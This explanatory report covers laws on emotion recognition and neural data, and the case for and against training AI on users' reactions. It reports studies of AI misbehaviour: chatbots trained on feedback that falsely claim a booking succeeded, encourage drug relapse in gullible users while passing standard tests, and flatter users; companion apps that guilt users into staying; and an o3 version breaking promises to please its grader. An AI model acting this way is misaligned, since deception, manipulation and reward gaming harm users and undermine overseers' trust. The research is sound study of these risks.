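Several states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but they define it differently, so data from the same headset can be covered in one state and not in another. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information "inferred from nonneural information". Colorado also covers both parts of the nervous system, but only when a company uses or intends to use the data for identification. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system. Montana regulates neural data through its law on genetic privacy.

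An error-related potential recorded by electrodes is clearly neural data under California law. Under the CCPA, a company collecting it would need a risk assessment, and users could ask the company to limit how it uses the data. Once AB 1883 takes effect, an employer could not use an AI tool to collect the signal. The same signal might fall outside Colorado's definition if the developer only wanted to know whether a robot had made a mistake.

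It is less clear whether the law covers the fNIRS recordings that Santaniello and colleagues used to guide their robot. The stronger argument is that it does, because the device exists to measure brain activity and the exclusion for nonneural information is meant for data such as heart rate or eye movements. A company could argue that blood flow in the brain is also nonneural information, but that reading would exclude most brain scanning from a law meant to cover it.

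The exclusion creates a more practical gap. A smartwatch can supply a reward based on heart rate without collecting neural data, even though the nervous system controls the heart. A developer that wants a signal users can't easily fake therefore has a legal reason to choose the watch over the headset.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In May 2023 it published a policy statement on how this ban applies to biometric information. The statement defines this information much more broadly than most state laws do. Its definition includes images and recordings of an identifiable person's face, voice or characteristic movements, even if the company does not intend to identify them.

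The statement treats unsupported claims about accuracy as potentially deceptive. A company that advertises that its assistant "knows how you feel" would need evidence, but detectors often agree poorly with people's own reports of their feelings. The FTC also regards secret or unexpected collection and failure to assess foreseeable harm as possible signs of an unfair practice. The statement is guidance rather than a new law, so the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case.

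If the FTC wins a case against a company or settles with it, the agency may demand that the company delete models as well as data. For example, the FTC settled in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition and had used faces from their photos to develop its technology. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

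That wording applies whether or not the model still contains anyone's personal data. In Europe, a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data has a good chance of keeping it if the model is truly anonymous, but under an order like Everalbum's it would have to delete the model. Model deletion is therefore a much better deterrent for affect-based training, where the company wants the improved behaviour and has little use for the faces afterwards.

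It is uncertain how far such an order would reach. A reward model trained on unlawfully collected facial expressions was plainly developed with biometric information, but the assistant trained with that reward model received only its scores. The phrase "in part" is broad enough for the FTC to argue that the assistant must be deleted too. The company would object that this could destroy a product worth billions because of one small input. The FTC has obtained deletion of algorithms in several other settlements, including one in 2022 with the diet company WW over children's data, but these orders bind only the companies concerned.

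### What China asks of companion services

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft interim measures on human-like AI services that directly addressed emotion recognition and AI training. The following details come from that draft, so a company operating in China would need to check them against the final measures.

The draft covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. Providers had to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess their emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy. A provider that found extreme emotions or addiction had to intervene. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

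The Chinese draft would have required some emotion inference, whereas European law mostly governs whether a company may do it. The draft did not specify a method, so a text service could presumably comply by analysing messages, without a camera or microphone.

The draft was stricter on training than most American laws. A provider could not use interaction data or sensitive personal information to train models unless another law allowed it or the user gave *separate consent*, meaning consent to that specific use rather than to a long list of terms. Interaction data would include typed complaints and expressions of affection, which American biometric laws do not cover. A provider could therefore be required to detect a user's misery but still need permission to train its model on that conversation.

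The draft also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or foster emotional dependence. A company that trained its model with rewards for how attached users became would have trouble arguing that attachment was only a training goal and not a design goal.

### Duties to notice distress

American laws on companion chatbots also require operators to attend to users' distress, but they require less monitoring than the Chinese draft. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol. From July 2027, operators covered by the California law must also submit reports, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

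These duties mostly concern what users express. A chatbot can respond to "I want to die" without estimating the user's mood from their voice, and neither law requires it to check ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, for signs of sadness. An operator could not plausibly claim that these laws require it to collect every user's facial expressions.

A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" in therapy. New York requires companion apps to do a limited form of this detection. The Illinois law is meant to protect the quality of professional care, while the New York law is meant to make sure that apps respond to emergencies. A company that sells the same model to clinics and consumers would have to configure it differently for each.

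Two California laws could conflict when an employer offers its staff a companion chatbot for their wellbeing. SB 243 requires the operator to respond to suicidal statements, while AB 1883 forbids the employer from using AI to infer employees' emotional states. The safety clause would not resolve this conflict if it is read narrowly. The employer would be best protected if an outside operator ran the service, the employer received no information about individual employees, and the service detected only explicit statements of danger.

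Neither the New York nor the California companion law prohibits training on the messages that its crisis protocol flags. In California, the CCPA's limits on unexpected uses of personal information would still apply to most large operators. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die would be unlikely to expect the company to use that message to make its next model more engaging.

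## What are the benefits and dangers of training AI on how users feel?

Training AI on people's reactions could correct faults that ratings miss, because people react to bad answers they wouldn't bother to rate. But it also rewards whatever pleases people, and flattery often does that more easily than help. The evidence from large products concerns thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and heart emoji, so conclusions about training on faces and voices are partly inference.

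### The case for learning from reactions

Most users never say how well an assistant did. Only about one reply in a thousand from Meta's chatbot received a heart, and people who press such buttons may differ from those who don't. Someone who gets a confusing answer about their pension may blame themselves, reread it twice and close the app without leaving a rating, even though their behaviour shows that something was wrong.

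*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tries to use such behaviour by training language models on the mouse and eye movements of people reading the models' answers. This requires no effort from readers, but the reward model needs their movements as input, so the developer has to show people a fresh set of answers in every round of training. Meta's reward model, by contrast, can score a reply that nobody has read.

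Reactions also come from the people the system is meant to serve. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. For example, an annotator comparing two replies to a widow is probably not grieving and may prefer the more polished one.

Some people, such as small children, people with dementia and those struggling in a second language, can't write a useful complaint, so they have almost no influence on a system that learns only from ratings and typed criticism. They could have some influence if the system also learned from their faces and voices. A developer would have to test its emotion detector on these groups in particular, since software is likely to misread the expressions of some of their members.

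Training on users' feelings may also make AI safer. An assistant might answer a question about a headache with an accurate list of causes that starts with a brain tumour. A rater checking facts would approve it. Penalizing the model when users are alarmed could teach it to put the common causes first. The sketch experiment by Jaques and her colleagues suggests this kind of learning can work, since new viewers preferred the retrained model's drawings.

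### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought human feelings could supply the values of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that fixed laws would not control such machines, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He proposed instead that simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, so that people's happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness penalised them. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness.

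Hibbard recognised in his proposal that a machine that maximised average happiness might earn reward by letting unhappy people die. He therefore warned against reducing values to a single number, and his model was a mother who values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine could produce the signs of happiness without the happiness. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky said that a euphoria drug would satisfy the proposed reward, as would enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and so would learn to connect happiness with friends, freedom and a loving family, and unhappiness with drug addiction.

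This reply is incomplete because a good model of the world helps a machine find the actions that earn the most reward but doesn't change what is rewarded. A machine rewarded for smiles could understand that friendship is better for people than a drug and still supply the drug, if the drug produced more smiles.

Yudkowsky later asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that this was an unfairly poor version of the idea, since any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. By then Hibbard had also revised the design so that the machine would keep learning what counts as happiness, and agreement from the humans it recognised would reinforce that learning.

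Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories*. One is that examples alone don't determine which category a machine learns. Suppose the training pictures show smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. The category "smiles" fits these labels, but so does "smiles and molecular smileys", because no molecular smiley appeared among the examples. Even black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels allow 2^65,536 pictures, and 2 to the power of that number ways of dividing them into positive and negative. The examples rule out only some of these divisions. Which of the rest the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and it may not be the one its designers intended.

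The other answer assumes that Hibbard has a perfect smile detector. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky argues that the revised design would have the same problem, because the machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing.

The argument about examples is now somewhat weaker for ordinary pictures, because modern image models classify them very well. It still matters in training, which searches for whatever scores highest and so tends to find the detector's odd mistakes. The argument about the perfect detector doesn't depend on mistakes, and Hibbard never really answered it.

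In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different flaw: the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the smiley-face argument moot. The two problems look closely related, since in both the machine earns its reward without doing the good that the reward was meant to measure. But Hibbard's version is more relevant to chatbots, which have no nanotechnology but can change what a person believes, expects or puts up with.

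### What happened at OpenAI and Meta

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was *sycophantic*: it pleased and agreed with users even when this meant saying something false or acting against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

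The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed the model's use of memory and newer data, so nobody can tell from this episode how much of the damage the ratings caused.

Training on users' reactions can teach a model to flatter, and such a model will pass a test that also relies on users' approval. OpenAI's safeguards failed for this reason. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the users' approval.

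Meta measured the trade-off in its experiment with hearts. A small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7% and lowered the model's helpfulness score by 4%. A weight three times as large raised hearts by 28% and lowered the score by 16%, although the paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness. The 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, and the training that produced it changed the manner of all the replies.

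The unwanted farewells account for little of that gain. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in the training data such replies were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. If that ratio still held, the extra farewells would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed, which is harder to call a fault.

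The method also had drawbacks. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it penalised some proper refusals because users seldom like being refused. The retrained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says that their day is going badly. A reply that ended by asking what was on the user's mind scored lower than one that ended with reassurance and a list of resources. Only the first reply invited the user to explain what was wrong, though it isn't obvious which was kinder.

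Hearts did give some information about whether new users would keep using the chatbot. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies they gave hearts to on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of using it a week or two later. But continued use doesn't show that they were better off. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people can easily become attached to a chatbot that is not doing them much good.

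### Why a slight preference for agreement grows

Training can amplify a bias that is barely noticeable in any one reaction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward, or roughly on whether the two tend to go together in the original model's replies. If each reply either endorses the belief or doesn't, a small amount of training changes the share that do by about

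β · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

Here p is the share of the original model's replies that endorse the belief, R₁ is their average reward, R₀ is the average reward of the other replies, and β measures the strength of the training. Suppose a user holds a false belief, 40% of the original model's replies endorse it, and those replies earn 0.2 more reward on average than the others. With β at 1, the share rises by 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or almost 5 percentage points, and more training raises it further.

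If people smile slightly more at agreement than at correction, a reward for smiles will push the model towards agreement, even if the users aren't gullible and the model has no intent to deceive. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A developer would still have to identify the replies that agree with a false belief, and users' smiles don't show which replies those are.

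### Simulated users and real ones

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how bad such training could get. To avoid harming real people, they took a small chatbot that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

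The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic, so that the only ones who rewarded encouragement were those whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before, since those tests seldom resemble a conversation with a vulnerable person.

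The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot's lies but left it discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

These results are evidence of what models can learn from a reward, but only weak evidence of how often models in real products learn it. The researchers chose feedback that manipulation could exploit, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The models are also old now. The GPT-4o update the following year showed that real users' ratings can contribute to serious sycophancy, but OpenAI's account does not report that the model picked out vulnerable users.

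Evidence from real conversations has since supported the premise that some users reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. These were a small minority, but those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs up more often than the average conversation. The study allows for a more innocent explanation, that people sometimes do want to hand a decision to someone else.

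### Does a warm manner make a model less reliable?

A system trained on users' feelings would probably become warmer, as Meta's did. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effects of warmth alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a warmer style, trained five models on the rewritten conversations, and asked the models factual and medical questions.

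The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. A warm model is therefore most likely to give a wrong answer to a user who is both sad and mistaken.

Any extra training might have done this, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as before or better. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, got a different result with a larger collection of the same kind of conversations. Training one small model on replies in their original tone cut its score in mathematics from 39% to 25% and its score for truthfulness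 from 74% to 65%. Training it on warm replies instead gave scores of 41% and 65%. They conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

Model size may partly explain the disagreement, since the cold-style control used much larger models than at least two of the three that Shi and colleagues trained. Their own results also give some reason to be wary of warmth. They tried an adaptive style that is warm for emotional support, firm when the user is wrong and direct for mathematics. It beat the uniformly warm style in all six comparisons on a test of honesty under pressure. The sensible conclusion is that uniform warmth is worse than warmth used only where it is appropriate. Unfortunately, rewarding a model for users' pleasant reactions pushes it towards uniform warmth.

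It is easy to overcorrect for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them significantly colder. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a reward that scores each reply separately may miss how sycophancy builds up over a conversation.

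### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, can become manipulative when a company wants people to keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The paper calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote them.

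The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry enough to argue, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app and criticize it.

The study doesn't establish how the apps came to behave this way, and their makers may have written the tactics into the characters' instructions. But the study does show that time spent is a poor measure of enjoyment, which is an argument for reading emotions. An app rewarded for engagement would count an angry user who stays to argue as a success, whereas one that recognised the anger could count it as a failure. Users who stay out of curiosity would still be hard to classify, because curiosity looks like interest.

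Meta's chatbot learned nearly the opposite habit, saying goodbye too early. A small difference in what a company measures can determine whether its chatbot prolongs conversations or cuts them short.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to seek high ratings for their own sake, whatever the rater favors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing how OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse.

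Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused the large change. The late version's honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

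This experiment did not involve users' feelings, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If the same thing happened with emotional rewards, a model might be considerate because it expected someone to score the user's mood. Such a model would be hard to distinguish from one that is considerate for better reasons, since the two behave alike as long as the score and the user's interests agree. Yudkowsky's machine is similar, since it pleases people for as long as that is the best way to get smiles.

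### What carries over to faces and voices

None of these works trained a model on users' faces or voices:

| Work | What the training rewarded or imitated | Whose reactions supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Thumbs up and down, among other rewards | Real users' |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | Real users' for the hearts |
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs up and down | Simulated users' |
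| Ibrahim and colleagues | Replies rewritten to sound warm | Nobody's |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Unknown, since they tested finished apps | Unknown |
| Højmark and colleagues | Scores from automatic graders | Nobody's |

The problem of amplified bias is the most likely to carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic of the reward. An extra 0.2 for agreement has the same effect on the calculation whether it comes from a thumbs-up or a smile.

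Some dangers could be worse when AI is trained on faces and voices. A camera can record a reaction to every reply instead of one in a thousand, so training could optimize much more strongly for users' reactions. Those reactions also come within seconds, whereas someone rating a recipe can try it first. A system that detects sadness or dependence in someone's voice also has more information for identifying vulnerable users than the simulated therapy chatbot, which had only text.

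In other respects, involuntary reactions might be safer. Few people would press a button to report that a compliment made them uneasy, but their unease might show on their faces. Such reactions are also a noisy signal, which is harder to exploit precisely. These reasons support running the experiment on a small scale, but they are too speculative to justify releasing a product.

### Feeling good and being well

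Suppose someone shows an assistant a business plan with a fatal flaw. Honest criticism makes them feel worse today (−1) but spares them a lot of misery next year (+3). Praise makes them feel better today (+1) but worse next year (−2). If the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, honest criticism has a total reward of −1 + 3γ and praise has 1 − 2γ, so criticism scores higher when γ is above 0.4. But if nobody measures how the person feels after they close the app, praise scores higher whatever the value of γ.

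People tend to favour praise when they judge an answer in the moment. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, even though sycophancy could harm their judgement. These ratings were deliberate, so the problem affects explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, as well as involuntary reactions, such as a smile.

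Training on long-term satisfaction is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult and has its own risks. OpenAI promised to give it heavy weight in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the failed update, which it blamed on too much attention to short-term feedback. Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes, such as whether a user comes back, are difficult to predict from individual replies. Coming back is also a doubtful sign of welfare, since people return to things they depend on. Training for long-term rewards could also repeat Hibbard's error of 2001. Williams and colleagues warn that doing it better could make manipulation more effective, because a model would have time to change the user.

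Researchers can measure pleasure, attachment and welfare separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes adjusting a chatbot's internal workings to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, for instance by joking, confiding in the user or simulating emotion. Researchers can then track how much people enjoy its company, how much they want more of it, and how they are doing in general. If people come to want more of the chatbot without enjoying it more or being better off, a reward based on demand for the product trains it toward the wrong goal.

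A person may be content for years because nobody has told them that their work is bad or their friend is dishonest. Many people would say that this person's life is going less well than it seems to them. On that view, a reward based only on feelings can't fully capture welfare, even if it measures those feelings perfectly over a lifetime. But feelings remain useful evidence, particularly of suffering, which is seldom good for people even when it can't be avoided.

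### Being watched and putting on a face

A user who clicks thumbs-down shares one opinion, but a recording of their face can also reveal that they are tired, have been crying or are not alone. The developer needs none of this to improve an answer. People who know they are being recorded may well guard their expressions, most of all when they ask about a debt, an illness or a divorce. The assistant would then learn least from the conversations where tact matters most. Recording people secretly would avoid this problem, but it would be worse because it would take away their choice.

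Other people may exaggerate their feelings. Visitors to the Amsterdam museum who believed their faces would train a game character made expressions that were easier to interpret. This is harmless in a game, but in a product it would give theatrical people more influence than reserved ones, and customers could discover that sounding furious gets them a refund. If the company values clear reactions, paid raters also have a reason to exaggerate, because looking delighted or disgusted on cue becomes part of their job, whatever they feel.

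Online comments show that some users already distrust training that aims to please them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected remarks about ChatGPT's flattery. One user wrote of sycophantic replies, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Many commenters blamed a deliberate business decision to keep people using the product. A few blamed RLHF, and others blamed users for rewarding agreement.

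People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and they were objecting to flattery rather than cameras, so their remarks can't show what share of the public would accept training on faces or voices. Their complaints do seem to conflict with the experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers higher. Some people may dislike flattery that others enjoy. The same person may also enjoy a compliment at first and resent it after learning why the machine gave it, in which case a camera would record only the enjoyment.

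## Which ways of training on feelings remain lawful, and do the limits fall in the right place?

Most ways of training AI on people's feelings remain lawful in both the EU and California. The bans protect people at work and, in the EU, in education. A company may still train AI on its customers' voices if it meets a list of duties, and far fewer duties apply to training on their words. These limits make it hard for employers and schools to infer emotions from people's faces, but they have much less effect on what an assistant learns to do to its users.

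### Six designs compared

The verdicts below are inferences from the rules described earlier. "Largely outside" means the rules on emotion recognition have little or no effect on the design, although general privacy law may still apply. California's workplace ban takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Design | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads paid raters' faces while they judge answers | Banned: it infers satisfaction in people at work | Banned for employees, unsettled for contractors: the law protects only "employees" |
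| A home assistant learns from its users' tone of voice | Allowed with duties: customers are outside the ban, but the detector is high-risk | Allowed with duties: training a system to infer mood from voices requires a risk assessment |
| A company mines customers' chat logs for frustration | Largely outside: the wording of a message is not biometric | Largely outside: the ban at work does not protect customers |
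| A school's tutoring software reads pupils' attention by webcam | Banned: the Commission counts inferring attention as emotion recognition | Allowed with duties: pupils are not employees, but privacy law covers observing them |
| Volunteers wear brain sensors in a university study | Largely outside: the system serves only scientific research | Largely outside: the volunteers are not employees |
| Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Largely outside: no software infers an emotion | Largely outside, for the same reason |

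The ban on the school tutor is the less certain of the two EU bans, because the Act's examples of emotions do not include attention. The European Commission objects to software that infers pupils' interest and attention, but not to eye tracking that only records where a student is looking. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) shows how close these two uses can be. In 2017 a business school in Paris used eye tracking and facial analysis to detect when students in online classes stopped paying attention, and alerted both the student and the professor. Cameras in some Chinese classrooms photographed pupils every second and judged whether they were focused by whether they were looking at the board. Looking is a poor measure of learning. One Chinese firm had a category, the "falsely earnest type", for pupils who listened attentively and still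 got bad grades. A tutor rewarded for holding pupils' gaze would probably learn to be eye-catching, which might not help them learn.

A single chat log can contain both biometric and non-biometric data. The rules on emotion recognition don't apply to a company that infers frustration only from the words "wrong again", but they do apply if it also uses how fast the user typed them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), they also apply if it uses the pattern of the user's clicks.

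Whether a study using brain sensors is lawful depends on who runs it and who wears the headset. California's law names the University of California as an employer and has no exemption for research, according to the text on GovBuddy. A laboratory that used an AI tool to record the brain activity of its own paid staff would break the ban, even if the same experiment on volunteers were lawful. In the EU, a company that ran the study to improve a product could not use the clear exemption for science and would have to rely on the disputed exemption for development before release.

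Under the rules in the table, a company may not read emotions from the faces of 200 paid adult raters who know about the camera, but it may analyse the voices of millions of customers at home, which looks backwards. The usual defence is that a customer can unplug the speaker, while a rater who refuses may lose the work. That is a good reason to protect raters, but a weaker reason to worry less about customers, who are affected by whatever the assistant learns.

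### The tone-of-voice assistant in full

Suppose a company sells a home voice assistant in Germany and California. After each reply, a detector scores how irritated the user sounds, and the company uses the scores as rewards when it trains the next version. The European Commission mentions virtual voice assistants that read customers' emotions as outside the workplace ban, but the company must still tell users about the detector and have a legal basis under the GDPR. From December 2027 it must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents starts on the same date. Publishing the detector as open-source software would not exempt it from these requirements, because the Act's open-source exclusion does not cover high-risk systems. In California, the company needs a risk assessment.

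**Processing on the device.** The company could leave the recordings on each user's speaker. The speaker would calculate how its owner's reactions should change the model and send back only that change. The company would then average the changes from, say, 10,000 speakers and apply the average to the next version.

This could affect who has to tell people about the detector, though it makes little difference to the detector's status under the AI Act, as the example of the mood-reading smartwatch shows. The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes. If the detector only helped the assistant respond to its owner, the owner might be the sole deployer, and nobody would have to inform a dinner guest. Once the company collects changes for training, it is using the detector for its own purposes and would find it hard to deny being a deployer.

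The benefit under data protection law is larger. The company holds no archive of voice recordings that someone could steal or reuse, which should help it show that its interests outweigh the intrusion. The changes can still reveal something about an individual, so the company should combine them before anyone can inspect a single user's contribution.

**Keeping only a score.** The company could instead process the recording on its servers, keep the irritation score and delete the audio. The AI Act still applies, because the system has already inferred the emotion. A long record of one user's scores can still count as health data under the GDPR, so the company is much better protected if it stores each score with the assistant's reply and without the account number.

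Deleting the audio also means that if the detector later turns out to misread people with strong accents, nobody can rescore the old conversations or find out how much damage the errors did. A sensible compromise is to delete most recordings immediately and keep a small sample from people who agreed to it.

**Asking users to opt in** does the most to solve the problems under the GDPR, especially if users mention an illness, but the detector would still be high-risk and users' consent would not cover their guests. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, people in California who exercise their privacy rights are entitled to equal service and price, unless a price difference reasonably reflects the value of their data. The company might therefore be able to offer a modest discount for taking part, but it should not give a worse assistant to people who exercise those rights.

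A company could have enough participants even if few users agreed. If 5% of a million users did, it would have 50,000. In the earlier smile example, a weak signal required about 2,500 users per version, so 50,000 would be enough to compare 20 versions. The more serious problem is that users who volunteer their voices may be unusually expressive or unusually fond of the product, and a larger sample of the same kind of people would not correct this.

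**Selling to employers.** If an employer buys the assistant for its staff and the detector stays on, the design moves from "allowed with duties" to "banned" in both places. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge discusses a similar purchase, in which a sales team wants software that analyses calls mainly to judge the customer's willingness to buy but can also pick up the salesperson's enthusiasm. The blog points out that the Commission's allowance for staff coaching is not in the Act itself, and that an employer who pays sales commission and ranks staff on a leaderboard would struggle to prove that the software had no effect on the working relationship.

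The obvious solution is a business edition with the detector turned off. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an early version of the state's bill would have banned workplace surveillance tools that incorporate emotion recognition technology. That might have covered a detector even when it was switched off. The final law bans only the use of a tool to recognise or infer emotional states. In California, the business edition still could not infer employees' moods from a transcript, although the AI Act would probably permit that.

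Training on home users' reactions may also have made the assistant itself able to detect irritation, which is a harder problem. A footnote in the Commission's 2025 guidelines extends the workplace ban to technology "capable of inferring emotions" when someone places it on the market. Taken literally, this could cover almost any good voice model. The Commission probably does not intend that, since it lets providers sell general-purpose systems whose terms exclude banned uses.

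### Does text escape too easily?

The main criticism of the EU rules is that they depend on the kind of data a company uses, while the harm depends on what the company does with it. Imagine two companion apps designed to keep lonely people talking. One detects sadness in the user's voice and the other detects it in typed messages. Both learn that a sad user will stay if the companion says it will miss them. The voice app's detector is classed as high-risk, and its maker must notify users and keep technical documentation. The text app's maker has none of these duties for its emotion analysis, although its users may be no better off.

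The podcast monologues and the simulated therapy chatbot strengthen this criticism, because they suggest that text can be as useful as voice to a manipulative developer.

Although the Act gives developers an incentive to switch to text, there is little evidence yet that it has made any of them do so. The best-documented large products learned from heart and thumb ratings, but chatbots are mostly text products, and ratings were the easiest feedback for their makers to collect. HireVue is a clearer case of substitution. In January 2021 the company announced that it had stopped analysing job applicants' faces in its video interviews, because the visual analysis added little, and would continue to analyse their words. But this happened before the EU's ban, and it concerned hiring rather than training an assistant. Hume AI still promotes learning from voices.

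One reply to the criticism is that people control their words better than their bodies. A user who types "fine, thanks" has chosen what to tell the assistant, but their voice may reveal anger or exhaustion they meant to hide. A microphone also picks up people who never spoke to the assistant. These differences justify special protection for faces, voices and brain signals, but they don't justify leaving text unprotected, because people also reveal more in writing than they intend. Someone who asks for recipes for one, then for help sleeping, and then chats about nothing in particular at three in the morning may not realise that software could infer loneliness from the pattern.

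In practice, a rule on text could restrict ordinary helpfulness. When a user types "SHORTER", a good assistant infers that the user found the last answer annoyingly long. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots in their logs refused fewer than 3% of requests, and that refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Most complaints therefore concerned poor answers, which developers need to know about. A broad ban would also conflict with laws in New York and California that require companion apps to detect suicidal messages.

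Some critics nevertheless want much wider bans. The EU's data protection authorities called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it except for certain health and research uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. EPIC wants emotion recognition banned in all contexts, and counts text among the data such systems use. Together, these two positions would ban sentiment analysis too, though EPIC does not say so. A language model can hardly process an upset message without detecting that the writer is upset, so a ban on inferring emotions from text would be unworkable for chatbots.

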